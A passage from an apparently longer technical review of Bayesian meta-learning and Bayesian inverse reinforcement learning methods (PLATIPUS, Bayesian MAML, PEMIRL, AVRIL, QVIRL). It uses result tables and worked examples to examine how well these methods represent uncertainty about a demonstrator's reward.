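The most relevant experiment uses photographs of celebrities. The learner sees five faces that share three attributes, such as wearing a hat, and five that don't. The true rule uses only two of the three attributes, so three rules fit the examples. Finn and colleagues sample several classifiers and assign each to the rule it fits best. Coverage is the number of rules that receive at least one classifier, and accuracy is measured on those rules. The last column is the average negative log-likelihood over the possible rules, where lower is better.

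| Method | Accuracy | Coverage (maximum 3) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 89.0% | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| MAML with plain noise | 84.3% | 1.89 | 0.68 |
| PLATIPUS, KL weight 0.05 | 88.3% | 1.59 | 0.67 |
| PLATIPUS, KL weight 0.15 | 87.8% | 1.94 | 0.56 |

PLATIPUS found almost twice as many rules as MAML, and its accuracy was about one point lower, which is within the margin of error. But adding noise to MAML's gradients, with no variational training, already raised coverage, the measure of how many rules are found, to 1.89. Variational training mainly improved accuracy, from 84.3% to 87.8%, and likelihood.

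Coverage also doesn't measure proportions. A learner with 98 samples on one rule and one on each of the others would score the full 3. Someone deciding whether to open the door in the corridor needs to know whether the bad reward has a probability of 1% or 24%. PLATIPUS's sample frequencies may be unreliable estimates of that probability, partly because Finn and colleagues multiply the KL term by 0.05 or 0.15 to get good results. With a weight below 1, the loss no longer gives a true lower bound.

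Disagreement between samples can still help select new data points. In a test where each task was to learn a line or a sine curve, the learner started with five points from a narrow part of the range and could get up to five more. PLATIPUS selected the point where its sampled curves disagreed most, and its error fell much faster over the first one to three added points than MAML's. MAML selected its points at random, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of selecting better points from the benefit of a better model.

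Finn and colleagues call their estimate of the posterior variance "relatively impoverished". The same $\sigma^2$ applies to every task, so the initial noise is the same whether a task's examples are clear or ambiguous. They suggest computing the variance from each task's examples.

### Bayesian MAML: particles that repel each other

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, reject a Gaussian for each task's weights. A posterior tends towards a Gaussian shape as data accumulate, but a few-shot task has too little data for that, and a neural network's posterior may be skewed or have several peaks. Bayesian MAML instead keeps $M$ complete sets of weights, called particles, and moves them together. The rule for moving them comes from Liu and Wang's *Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2016). Particle $m$ moves in the direction

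$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[k(\phi_j,\phi_m)\,\nabla_{\phi_j}\log p(\phi_j \mid D) + \nabla_{\phi_j}k(\phi_j,\phi_m)\right].$$

The kernel $k$ is close to 1 for neighbouring particles and close to 0 for distant ones. The first term moves a particle towards higher posterior density, using its neighbours' gradients as well as its own. The second pushes it away from its neighbours. For example, with a standard Gaussian posterior and the kernel $\exp(-\text{distance}^2/2)$, two particles that start almost together drift apart and settle at −0.74 and +0.74. If each particle followed only its own gradient, without the second term, both would end at 0, the MAP estimate. The two particles still understate the uncertainty, since their variance is 0.55 and the posterior's is 1.

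With one particle, the method reduces to MAML. With more, the outer loop learns all the starting positions jointly. The obvious outer loss is the negative log of the held-out data's average likelihood across particles, but Kim and colleagues argue that it can overfit because it again optimizes for a single best fit. To compute their alternative, the Chaser loss, the method first moves the particles using the task's training data, then moves a copy further using the held-out data as well. The outer loop adjusts the starting positions to shorten the distance between the two sets. The second set is only a rough stand-in for the true posterior, since one extra step was enough in their experiments.

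The repulsion seems to help when data are scarce. With only 100 or 1,000 sine-curve tasks for training, MAML and an ensemble of independent MAML networks overfitted badly, and Bayesian MAML did much better. It also beat the ensemble at classifying miniImageNet pictures and at choosing which pictures to have labelled. But ten particles were slightly less accurate than five, which Kim and colleagues suggest may be because the particle updates are sensitive to the kernel. Memory and computation grow with the number of particles, so for images they shared most of the network across particles and gave each one its own final layer.

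In the Bayesian MAML reinforcement learning experiments, each particle was a policy for a simulated robot, and the environment supplied the reward. Exploration improved, but that isn't evidence that the particles would represent uncertainty about what a demonstrator wants.

Kim and colleagues neither expect nor want their particles to cover the whole posterior. They argue that much of it would be meaningless for other tasks, so it is better to start in a region that has been useful before. This makes sense for learning quickly, but in reward inference it means that the particles mostly represent uncertainty among familiar goals, and may differ little when the demonstrator has an unfamiliar one.

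### When the Bayesian version is provably better

*Is Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta Learning Better than Model-Agnostic Meta Learning, Provably?* (Chen and Chen, 2022) proves that Bayesian MAML is better than MAML for linear regression. In the paper's setting, each task has its own coefficients and the noise is Gaussian. The Bayesian learner computes the exact posterior under a Gaussian prior centred on $\theta$, while MAML takes one gradient step.

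They prove that for any MAML step size, some prior strength gives the Bayesian learner a lower error, even with unlimited data. This is because no single step size can fully correct coefficients with different curvatures. If one coefficient has curvature 0.5 and another has curvature 2, a step size of 0.8 leaves 60% of the initial error in the first and overshoots by 60% in the second. A weak prior, with a precision of 0.05 on the same scale, leaves only 9% of the initial error in the first and 2% in the second.

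This advantage comes from solving the inner problem completely. It doesn't require a distribution over $\phi$, because the mean of a Gaussian posterior is also its MAP estimate. Chen and Chen note that the implicit-gradient method, which adds a quadratic penalty and returns one $\phi$, is a special case of their Bayesian formulation, and that their results carry over to it with small differences.

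A second result concerns the error from having a finite number of training tasks. Let $\eta$ be the number of coefficients divided by the number of data points per task. With standard Gaussian inputs and both numbers large, the leading constant in this error is $1+\eta$ for MAML at its best settings. For the Bayesian learner, it is 1 when $\eta \le 1$ and at most $\eta$ otherwise. With twice as many coefficients as data points, the constant is therefore 3 for MAML and at most 2 for the Bayesian learner. The Bayesian version also had the lowest error in experiments with small neural networks on sine curves, though its advantage shrank as tasks or data increased. Chen and Chen leave overparameterised networks to future work.

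The first theorem would not apply to rewards even if the reward were linear, because it assumes that the data provide some minimum amount of information about every direction of the coefficients. Demonstrations from one environment provide no information about potential shaping.

### Good predictions, unrecognisable weights

Newer methods train a network to take in a dataset and output an approximate posterior over a model's parameters, with no gradient steps on the new task. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training such a network. The first, based on the forward KL divergence, samples parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, and trains the network to give those parameters a high probability. The second, based on the reverse KL divergence, scores the parameters the network proposes by how well they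 explain the data. When a posterior has several peaks, the forward method's approximation tends to spread over all of them, while the reverse method's tends to cover only one.

The table shows their results for a transformer with a flexible output distribution, trained the second way. The distance is the squared Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one set of samples would have to move to match the other.

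| Task | Prediction error, prior | Prediction error, trained | Distance to MCMC samples, prior | Distance to MCMC samples, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 100 inputs | 202.6 | 29.4 | 13.53 | 4.90 |
| Small neural network, 1 input | 65.94 | 0.39 | 11.21 | 11.21 |
| Small neural network, 25 inputs | 831.6 | 102.6 | 36.46 | 36.00 |

For linear regression, the trained network improves on the prior by both measures. For a neural network with one input, its predictions are about 170 times better than the prior's, but the weights it infers are no closer to the MCMC samples than random draws from the prior are. Mittal and colleagues warn that MCMC is a crude reference here. Forward training did no better on the weights of these networks, and its predictions were far worse.

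One likely reason is that very different weights can encode the same function. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) describes how this happens in a simple linear network, where hidden units can swap places, a pair of weights can both change sign, and one weight can grow while its partner shrinks. With 20 hidden units, swaps and sign changes alone give about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ versions of each function. Most priors don't treat rescaled versions equally. Weights of 2 and 3 give the same function as weights of 6 and 1, because both pairs multiply to 6, but a standard Gaussian prior makes the first pair about 160,000 times as probable. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, cites evidence that posteriors over weights become less informative as models grow.

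Priors over weights can nevertheless describe functions well. Rochussen and Fortuin learned Gaussian weight priors whose sampled functions were almost indistinguishable from the training functions, even for abrupt steps. When they compared six inference methods, the learned priors almost always improved predictions, but large differences between the methods remained, so a good prior doesn't make up for poor inference. With only two training datasets, a fully learned prior overfitted, and the best results came from learning 80% of the prior and fixing the rest. Their own inference method fits the last layer directly to the observed outputs. That step isn't possible in reward inference, because demonstrations show actions and never reward values.

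### What the transfer to rewards would take

Bayesian MAML's particle updates suit the maximum-entropy model in one respect, because they need only the gradient of the log posterior, and MandRIL already computes the likelihood part of that gradient. Unlike MCMC, they therefore don't need the normaliser $Z$. The first of Kim and colleagues' outer losses does need $Z$, because it weights each particle by its likelihood, but their Chaser loss does not.

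Bayesian MAML and PLATIPUS need more planning than MandRIL because each particle or sample has its own reward, and so its own planning problem at every gradient step. With 20 steps on a new task, MandRIL solves 20 problems, Bayesian MAML with five particles would solve 100, and PLATIPUS with ten samples would solve 201, including one to shift the centre of the noise. All three are far below the 5,000 that the MCMC sampler would need. One training pass through the household tasks with a single inner step takes MandRIL 2,008 planning problems. The same pass would take PLATIPUS about 3,012, if both groups of demonstrations come from the same house, and would take Bayesian MAML with five particles 10,040.

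Training must also differentiate through those solutions. For each particle, the outer loop requires the derivative of the expected visits with respect to the reward. In SpriteWorld, with one reward for each of 400 cells, this derivative is a matrix of 160,000 numbers per particle. Xu and colleagues keep only the diagonal. The same shortcut here would introduce an error into every particle's outer gradient, and those errors would spread between particles because the kernel makes each particle's step depend on its neighbours' gradients.

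Making the particles differ in what they reward is harder. Repulsion between weights can produce five particles with different weights that all encode "take the cup to the bedroom". Measuring the distance between the reward maps instead would fix this, and it takes little computation because the learner already evaluates the reward everywhere in the house. But the particles could then separate by potential shaping, which does not change behaviour in that house. Measuring the distance between policies would prevent both problems, but it would also discard differences that might matter in another house.

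Even five well-separated particles give coarse probabilities, because each one counts for 20%. In the corridor, a 5.6% probability of reward C was enough to make the cautious CVaR learner decline the new action. Five particles would most likely all represent reward A, in which case the same learner would take the new action.

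## PEMIRL: uncertainty confined to a task variable

Five particles are coarse because each one is a complete network, and most of a network describes things that household tasks have in common, such as what a cup looks like. PEMIRL (Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning), by Yu and colleagues, uses a single network for everything the tasks share and represents their differences with a short list of numbers, $m$. It learns a reward $f_\theta(s,a,m)$. In a maze, for example, different values of $m$ could stand for different goal positions. A second network, the encoder $q_\psi(m \mid \tau)$, takes one demonstration $\tau$ and returns a probability distribution over $m$. The learner then needs a posterior over perhaps three numbers instead of thousands of weights, and it gets one by running the encoder once, without gradient steps or planning.

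Unlike MandRIL, PEMIRL doesn't need known transition probabilities or demonstrations sorted by task. The demonstrations aren't labeled with values of $m$, and the meaning of $m$ isn't specified in advance.

### Giving the task variable a meaning

Nothing in the maximum-entropy likelihood forces the reward network to use $m$. It could ignore $m$ and learn one average reward for every task. PEMIRL therefore also maximises the mutual information between $m$ and behaviour, which measures how much a trajectory reveals about $m$:

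$$I(m;\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(m \mid \tau) - \log p(m)\right].$$

Suppose $m$ has two equally likely values, "kitchen" and "bedroom". The mutual information between $m$ and the trajectory is 0 if the reward does not depend on $m$, 0.37 if every trajectory identifies $m$ with 90% confidence, and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ if every trajectory identifies $m$ with certainty.

The full objective adds two penalties:

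$$\min_{\theta,\psi}\; -I(m;\tau) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\left(p_E(\tau \mid m)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau \mid m)\right)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\left(p_\theta(m \mid \tau)\,\|\,q_\psi(m \mid \tau)\right)\right].$$

The $\alpha$ term is small when the reward predicts the demonstrators' behaviour, $p_E$. The $\beta$ term is small when the encoder agrees with the true posterior over $m$ under the learned reward. That posterior is unknown, but with $\beta = 1$ it appears once with each sign and cancels. With $\alpha = 1$ as well, the learner has to maximise

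$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\left(p_E(\tau \mid m)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau \mid m)\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{m,\;\tau \sim p_\theta(\tau \mid m)}\left[\log q_\psi(m \mid \tau)\right].$$

To estimate the last term, the learner picks a value of $m$, generates behaviour to pursue it, and checks how much probability the encoder gives to that value. For a fixed reward and prior, the best-scoring encoder is the exact posterior. In the experiments, Yu and colleagues multiply this term by 0.1, which is equivalent to setting $\alpha$ to 10.

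The learner doesn't know the prior $p(m)$ either. To sample from it, PEMIRL picks a random demonstration and draws $m$ from the encoder's output. The encoder therefore defines the prior as well as approximating the posterior, and nothing fixes the scale of $m$. If the encoder shrank every value tenfold and the reward network scaled it back up, the rewards would be the same, but the variance of $q$ would be 100 times smaller. The width of $q$ alone is a poor measure of uncertainty about the reward, which depends on how much the reward changes across the likely values of $m$.

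### Training without the normaliser

Matching the demonstrations would normally require $Z$, the sum over all possible trajectories. PEMIRL avoids it with adversarial IRL, which trains a policy $\pi$ alongside the reward. A classifier, called the discriminator, estimates the probability that an action came from a demonstration and not from the policy:

$$D(s,a,m) = \frac{1}{1 + \pi(a \mid s,m)\, e^{-f_\theta(s,a,m)}}.$$

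Suppose that in some state the demonstrators go left 90% of the time and the policy goes left 50% of the time. The best discriminator gives left a score of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 and right a score of 0.17. The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log\pi$. This reward is +0.59 for left and −1.61 for right, so the policy learns to go left more often. Once the policy goes left 90% of the time, both rewards are zero and the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy from the demonstrators. The calculation needs only recorded and simulated actions.

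In each round of training, the encoder infers $m$ for a batch of demonstrations, and the policy runs in the simulator with each $m$ held fixed. PEMIRL then trains the encoder to recover $m$ from those runs. It updates the reward both to improve the discriminator and to favour runs from which the encoder recovers $m$ easily over runs that could have come from a different $m$. Finally, it improves the policy.

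The second reward update is unbiased only if the policy is already optimal for the current reward, which is rarely true during training. The derivation also assumes deterministic transitions, since it uses the trajectory formula that Gleave and Toyer showed to be unsound when transitions are random. In practice, PEMIRL still worked with a little randomness. In a 60 by 100 cm maze with random noise of about 1 cm in each movement, its average return was −17.4, compared with −30.6 for the best imitation method.

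To help the reward transfer, Yu and colleagues split it into a part that depends only on the state and $m$, and a potential-shaping part. The first part is meant to represent the goal, and the second to absorb whatever helps only in the training environment.

### One demonstration, then a changed environment

If the environment stays the same, a learner can often succeed by copying, so Yu and colleagues changed the environment after the demonstration. In the first test, a point has to get around a barrier to reach a goal, and they moved the barrier to the other side of the maze. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" has to walk in the demonstrated direction, and they shortened and disabled its two front legs.

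The PEMIRL paper compares its method with two imitation methods that also infer a task variable, Meta-IL and Meta-InfoGAIL, and with ordinary adversarial IRL (AIRL), which has no task variable. Some rows of the table show results for a policy reused from training, and the rest are for a new policy trained in the changed environment using the inferred reward or, for Meta-InfoGAIL, the discriminator's output.

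| Method | Moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-IL, reused policy | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL, reused policy | −29.40 | −51.08 |
| PEMIRL, reused policy | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| AIRL, new policy | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL, new policy | −29.72 | −38.73 |
| PEMIRL, new policy | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |

With the barrier moved, a policy retrained on PEMIRL's inferred reward closed about 84% of the gap between the best alternative and the expert. PEMIRL's own policy failed like the others, so the benefit came from retraining. In the original environments, PEMIRL had no consistent advantage over imitation. Its return was −7.4 in the maze, compared with −6.7 for Meta-IL, and 846 for the ant, compared with 872 for Meta-InfoGAIL.

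The maze tests inference better than the ant does, because the maze goals used at test time were new. PEMIRL trained on 100 maze tasks but only two ant tasks, walking forward and walking backward. The ant result shows that the learned reward still works when the ant's body changes, but the encoder only had to distinguish between two goals from training.

Without the mutual-information term, the return in the altered maze fell to −39.2, worse than any method in the table. In the same ablations, the complete method scored −14.1 instead of −9.04, and Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Both figures are far better than −29. The size of $m$ mattered less. The return was −10.6 with one number, −14.1 with three and −15.4 with five, although Yu and colleagues put the true number at three.

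### What PEMIRL does with its posterior

On a new task, PEMIRL draws one value of $m$ from the encoder's distribution and trains a policy for the corresponding reward, ignoring the rest of the distribution. In the corridor example, a learner that drew one reward after two lefts would draw A or B 76% of the time and then take the new action. Its average payoff would be −1.25, whereas declining would give 0.

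Using the whole posterior would take little extra computation. The learner could draw 1,000 values of $m$, average the rewards they produce, and train one policy for the average. Most of the computation goes into training the policy, which took 5.4 million simulation steps in the altered maze, compared with 4 million using the true reward. Averaging the values of $m$ instead would not generally give the mean reward, just as averaging network weights would not.

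However, the accuracy of the average depends on how well the encoder's distribution $q$ matches the true posterior. Suppose a demonstration stops early and fits two goals equally well, one at $m = -1$ and one at $m = +1$. If $q$ is a Gaussian, its best fit to this posterior has mean 0 and variance 1. About 38% of its draws fall within half a unit of 0, and values there may represent a goal between the two that nobody wants.

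Yu and colleagues' main experiments measure return, so they don't show whether the encoder's confidence is accurate. The trained policy $\pi(a \mid s,m)$ can be used to check this without further planning, because it gives the probability of each recorded action under any $m$. Multiplying these probabilities gives a likelihood for $m$, and Bayes' rule then gives a posterior to compare with $q$. The check would be accurate only in the training environment, and only if the policy is close to optimal for the learned reward.

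Yu and colleagues' encoder takes one demonstration at a time, so combining several demonstrations of the same task requires another calculation. Multiplying the encoder's outputs would count the prior once for each demonstration, so the learner has to divide out the extra copies. If the prior is Gaussian with variance 1 and each of two demonstrations alone reduces the variance to 0.5, the combined variance is $1/(2+2-1)$, or about 0.33.

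PEMIRL also has no distribution over $\theta$, the weights of the reward network. It is therefore closest to empirical Bayes.

### Aims outside the family

A posterior over $m$ alone cannot represent rewards that no value of $m$ expresses. If every training demonstration heads for a single place, each value of $m$ may represent one destination, and no value would then express the aim of a demonstrator who patrols between two places. The encoder would still return a distribution, perhaps centred on a point between them, and widening it would only include more single destinations. MandRIL can at least change every weight of its network when given a new kind of task, although five demonstrations may not change them in the right way.

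The likelihood check would help here too. If no value of $m$ makes the recorded actions reasonably probable, the aim is probably outside the family, or the demonstrator model is wrong. PEMIRL doesn't perform this check. Choi and Kim's model, by contrast, always assigns some probability to a new reward.

In *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Tamboli and colleagues (2023) object that policies conditioned on a task variable can't transfer as a whole to tasks outside the class they were trained on. Their method, MH-AIRL, adds a second hidden variable that changes at every step and selects a skill, such as moving up or moving left. It beat PEMIRL on four long tasks, including one where a robot had to complete four kitchen jobs in order. The learner received the task variable at test time, so the tests compared policies, not how well the methods infer aims.

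Skills learned on one set of goals also sped up learning in two new mazes, but the environment in those mazes supplied a reward for reaching the goal. MH-AIRL therefore helps a robot act outside the training class more than it helps the robot infer things about a demonstrator.

### A test on Arctic ships

PEMIRL was originally tested on tasks designed to be clearly different. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) asked whether a task variable is useful when nobody knows whether the demonstrators' aims differ. They used 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, with $m$ representing whatever was distinctive about a ship. The learner inferred $m$ from three voyages by each test ship, then predicted that ship's moves on other voyages.

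A shared neural reward predicted the moves much better than a shared linear one. Adding the task variable $m$ to the neural reward lowered the typical probability of a ship's actual move by 16.5%. PEMIRL still beat the linear reward, so a comparison with that alone would have hidden this drop. Most of the differences between ships came from their routes and the ice, which the shared reward could already take into account. The encoder was active, but much of the information it stored was already in the ship's recorded characteristics.

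This isn't strong evidence against PEMIRL for household tasks, because the learner already knew each ship's destination, which is the part of an aim that $m$ represents in Yu and colleagues' maze.

A follow-up test gives more reason to doubt the posterior. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues generated voyages by artificial ships, each with one of two known habits that favoured different compass directions. Knowing the true habit would have improved predictions, but a classifier that tried to identify it from the encoder's output was right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The test used one training run and ten test ships.

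The choice of code also had a large effect. This version of PEMIRL was adapted from Chen, Tamboli and colleagues' implementation, which produced PEMIRL's poor result in Liu and Zhang's comparison. Yu and colleagues' original code predicted the Arctic voyages better than both the adapted version and the shared neural reward, probably because it also trains the policy to imitate the demonstrations directly. But the variance of its encoder collapsed during training, so unless the reward was very sensitive to small changes in $m$, the distribution over aims had shrunk to almost a single point.

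### Large populations

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends PEMIRL to large numbers of interacting agents. A taxi driver's best move depends on where the other taxis are, and tracking each one separately quickly becomes infeasible. A mean field game replaces the other agents with $\mu$, the share of the population in each state. The reward becomes $f(s,a,\mu,m)$, where $m$ is a type, such as a preference for long trips.

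Nobody labels the types, so the learner has to estimate where each type's population is. It weights every trajectory by the encoder's probability for that type:

$$\hat\mu_t(s \mid m) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[q(m \mid \tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t = s\}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[q(m \mid \tau)\right]}.$$

Chen, Lin and colleagues omit the denominator, but the shares don't sum to one without it. Suppose three taxis have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 of being type 1, and the first two are at the airport. The estimated share of type 1 taxis that are at the airport is 1.5/1.6, or 94%, and the share for type 2 is 0.5/1.4, or 36%. The method uses the encoder's probabilities as weights, whereas PEMIRL only draws from them. But when the method infers the reward behind a new demonstration, it again draws a single $m$.

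All the experiments used two types. In the simulation of virus infection, for example, the types differed in how much they disliked social distancing. In this simulation and those of malware and product investment, the method produced policies close to the experts', while two methods without a type variable did much worse.

Chen, Lin and colleagues then applied the method to a month of taxi records from part of Queens, New York. Average profit was 2.3% to 3.4% higher than with an earlier model of the same market, depending on the price cap, but the number of passengers served was 0.4% to 0.7% lower. They calculated profit with a function that depends on the inferred type, which may favour their own policy. They also could not check the encoder's inferences against the true types, because the records do not include them.

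The model also puts each type in a separate game where all players share that type. This preserves the existing theory of mean field games but leaves out how drivers with different preferences compete for the same passengers in Queens.

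## AVRIL and QVIRL: fitting an approximate posterior

PEMIRL's posterior covers only the aims that its task variable can express. AVRIL and QVIRL instead put a distribution on the reward of every state and action. They work on one task at a time, without learning from earlier ones, and fit the distribution by gradient descent. This usually takes minutes, while ValueWalk's sampling takes hours.

### The variational bound

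Variational inference starts with a family of simple distributions $q(r)$, such as Gaussians, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Measuring that closeness directly would require the infeasible sum $p(D)$, but the following identity avoids it:

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid r)\right] - \text{KL}\left(q(r)\,\|\,p(r)\right)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \text{KL}\left(q(r)\,\|\,p(r \mid D)\right).$$

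The left side doesn't depend on $q$, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the last term, the distance from $q$ to the posterior. The first part of the bound is high when the rewards in $q$ explain the demonstrations, and the second part penalizes $q$ for moving away from the prior.

In the corridor after two lefts, $\log p(D)$ is −1.06. If $q$ stays at the prior, with a third of the probability on each reward, the bound is −1.97. Putting all the probability on the MAP reward A raises the bound to −1.35. The bound equals $\log p(D)$ only when $q$ is the exact posterior.

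With three rewards, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. In a large environment, the first part of the bound requires the Q-values for every sampled reward, and gradient descent also requires the derivatives of those Q-values with respect to the reward. Computing them would mean differentiating through the solution of a planning problem at every training step.

### AVRIL: a reward encoder and one Q-network

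Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid planning by training two networks together. The first, the encoder, takes a state and action and returns the mean and variance of a Gaussian over the reward, $q_\phi$. The second, $Q_\theta$, returns a single Q-value. Their method, AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning), maximises the sum over recorded steps of

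$$\log \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,b)}} - \text{KL}\left(q_\phi(R(s,a))\,\|\,p(R(s,a))\right) + \lambda \log q_\phi\left(Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\right).$$

The first term is high when the Q-network predicts the demonstrator's actions. Using it alone would be ordinary imitation, with no reward involved. The second term keeps the encoder near the prior. The third links the two networks. It is high when the encoder gives a high probability density to $Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')$, the reward that the Q-network implies for that step. This is a soft version of the Bellman equation, and $\lambda$ sets how strictly it applies.

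AVRIL needs only recorded data, so it suits medicine, where a half-trained policy can't be tried out on patients. Chan and van der Schaar tested it on daily intensive-care records, predicting whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator and, in a second task, whether they would also give antibiotics. AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision in both tasks. The reward it learned for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average, as one would hope.

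Nobody knows the doctors' true reward, so we can't use these records to check whether AVRIL's uncertainty is right. To check it, Chan and van der Schaar use a gridworld, in which the reward's standard deviation is largest where the demonstrator rarely went. But they plot the standard deviation on a relative scale, so the plot would look the same if the encoder's standard deviations were all ten times too small.

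### Why one Q-function shrinks the uncertainty

Each reward has its own Q-values, so one Q-function can't reflect a distribution of rewards, as Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge. In AVRIL's objective, the demonstrations affect the encoder only through $Q_\theta$. Computing the true bound would involve scoring many sampled rewards by how well each explains the behaviour, but AVRIL scores only one set of Q-values.

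A short calculation shows what this does to the variance. Suppose the Q-network implies a reward of 0 for some step, and the prior on that reward is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $v$. Maximising the last two terms over the encoder's output gives a mean of 0 and a variance of

$$\sigma^2 = (1-\lambda)\,v.$$

The encoder's variance is 80% of the prior variance when $\lambda = 0.2$ and 10% when $\lambda = 0.9$. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the objective grows without limit as the variance shrinks to zero. The formula doesn't depend on the demonstrations, so the encoder's uncertainty about this reward would be the same after one demonstration or a thousand. If the implied reward isn't 0, the percentages change, but the variance still collapses to zero when $\lambda$ is above 1.

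Bajgar and colleagues found this sensitivity when they compared QVIRL with AVRIL on a 3-by-3 grid. With $\lambda = 0.1$, AVRIL's posterior was essentially the prior. With $\lambda = 0.2$, its standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, compared with 40 to 64 in ValueWalk's samples for those states. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it was below 0.001 in eight states. The posterior collapsed at a smaller $\lambda$ than the formula suggests, perhaps because all the actions in a state shared one reward, so several implied rewards constrained it at once. Chan and van der Schaar don't explain how to choose $\lambda$.

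Bajgar and colleagues had already found in the ValueWalk paper that AVRIL's posterior made the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle in a 3-by-3 grid extremely unlikely. AVRIL also predicted new expert actions poorly in the spacecraft-landing task. With the fewest demonstrations, it gave them an average log-probability of about −10, equivalent to a probability of roughly 1 in 20,000, whereas guessing uniformly among the four possible actions would give 1 in 4.

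*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies AVRIL's objective to language models. It notes that training is further complicated because the reward changes while the Q-network trains, whereas Q-learning normally uses a fixed reward.

### QVIRL: a distribution over Q-values

QVIRL, short for Q-based Variational IRL, puts the distribution on the Q-values and works out the rewards from them. ValueWalk does the same by sampling, but QVIRL fits a Gaussian. For any state and action, its encoder returns a mean $\mu$, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and an embedding $e$, a short list of numbers that describes the pair. The covariance between two Q-values is

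$$\text{Cov}(Q_i, Q_j) = \sigma_i\,\sigma_j\,k(e_i, e_j),$$

where the kernel $k$ is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In continuous environments this defines a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian.

The covariances matter because demonstrations reveal differences between Q-values much better than their overall level. They matter again when QVIRL recovers the reward. Write $V(s')$ for the highest Q-value in the next state. With a single possible next state, the inverse Bellman equation gives $R = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$, so

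$$\text{Var}(R) = \text{Var}(Q) - 2\gamma\,\text{Cov}(Q,V) + \gamma^2\,\text{Var}(V).$$

Suppose $Q$ and $V$ each have a standard deviation of 10, their correlation is 0.95 and $\gamma = 0.9$. The reward's variance is then 100 − 171 + 81 = 10. It would be 181 if we ignored the correlation, and zero if we treated both values as known, as AVRIL does with its Q-network.

The highest of several Gaussian variables isn't itself Gaussian, so QVIRL uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two actions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the mean of the larger Q-value is exactly

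$$\mu_1\Phi(\nu) + \mu_2\Phi(-\nu) + \omega\,\varphi(\nu), \qquad \nu = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\omega},$$

where $\omega$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two Q-values, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard Gaussian. A similar formula gives the variance. Clark's method replaces the maximum with a Gaussian that has this mean and variance, then compares it with the third action, and so on.

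For two independent action values with mean 0 and variance 1, the maximum has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. Bajgar and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that uses the distribution of whichever action has the highest mean. In this example, that rule would give a mean of 0, undervaluing the next state and overestimating the reward by 0.51 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The simpler rule avoids this error when one action is clearly best, and it worked well in most of their tests.

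The likelihood needs another approximation, because averaging a Boltzmann choice probability over Gaussian Q-values has no exact formula. QVIRL borrows one from Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, who wanted to average the predictions of many image classifiers without running them all:

$$p(a \mid s) \approx \left[\sum_{a'} \exp\left(-\frac{\beta(\mu_a - \mu_{a'})}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{3}{\pi^2}\beta^2\,\omega_{aa'}^2}}\right)\right]^{-1}.$$

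Uncertainty about the difference between two actions' Q-values, $\omega_{aa'}$, makes the predicted choice probabilities more even. In the corridor, a known gap of 1 with $\beta = 2$ gives left a probability of 88%. If the gap has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability falls to 79%. If each Q-value had a standard deviation of 10 and we ignored their correlation, it would be 53%, close to an even choice. Bajgar and colleagues found that the formula agreed reasonably well with 10,000 random samples, though less well as the correlation fell. Training became unstable when they used random samples instead of the formula.

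QVIRL then minimises

$$-\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log p(a \mid s) + \text{KL}\left(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\right).$$

Bajgar and colleagues call this loss similar to the ELBO, but the ELBO takes the logarithm of the likelihood for each reward and then averages, whereas QVIRL averages the probability of each action over rewards before taking the logarithm. One reward can therefore explain the first step and a different reward the second. In the corridor, the distribution that minimises a loss of this form gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.68, 0.08 and 0.24. The exact posterior is 0.75, 0.01 and 0.24, so the loss leaves too much probability on B, which two steps to the left had almost ruled out.

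### Calibration on 100 gridworlds

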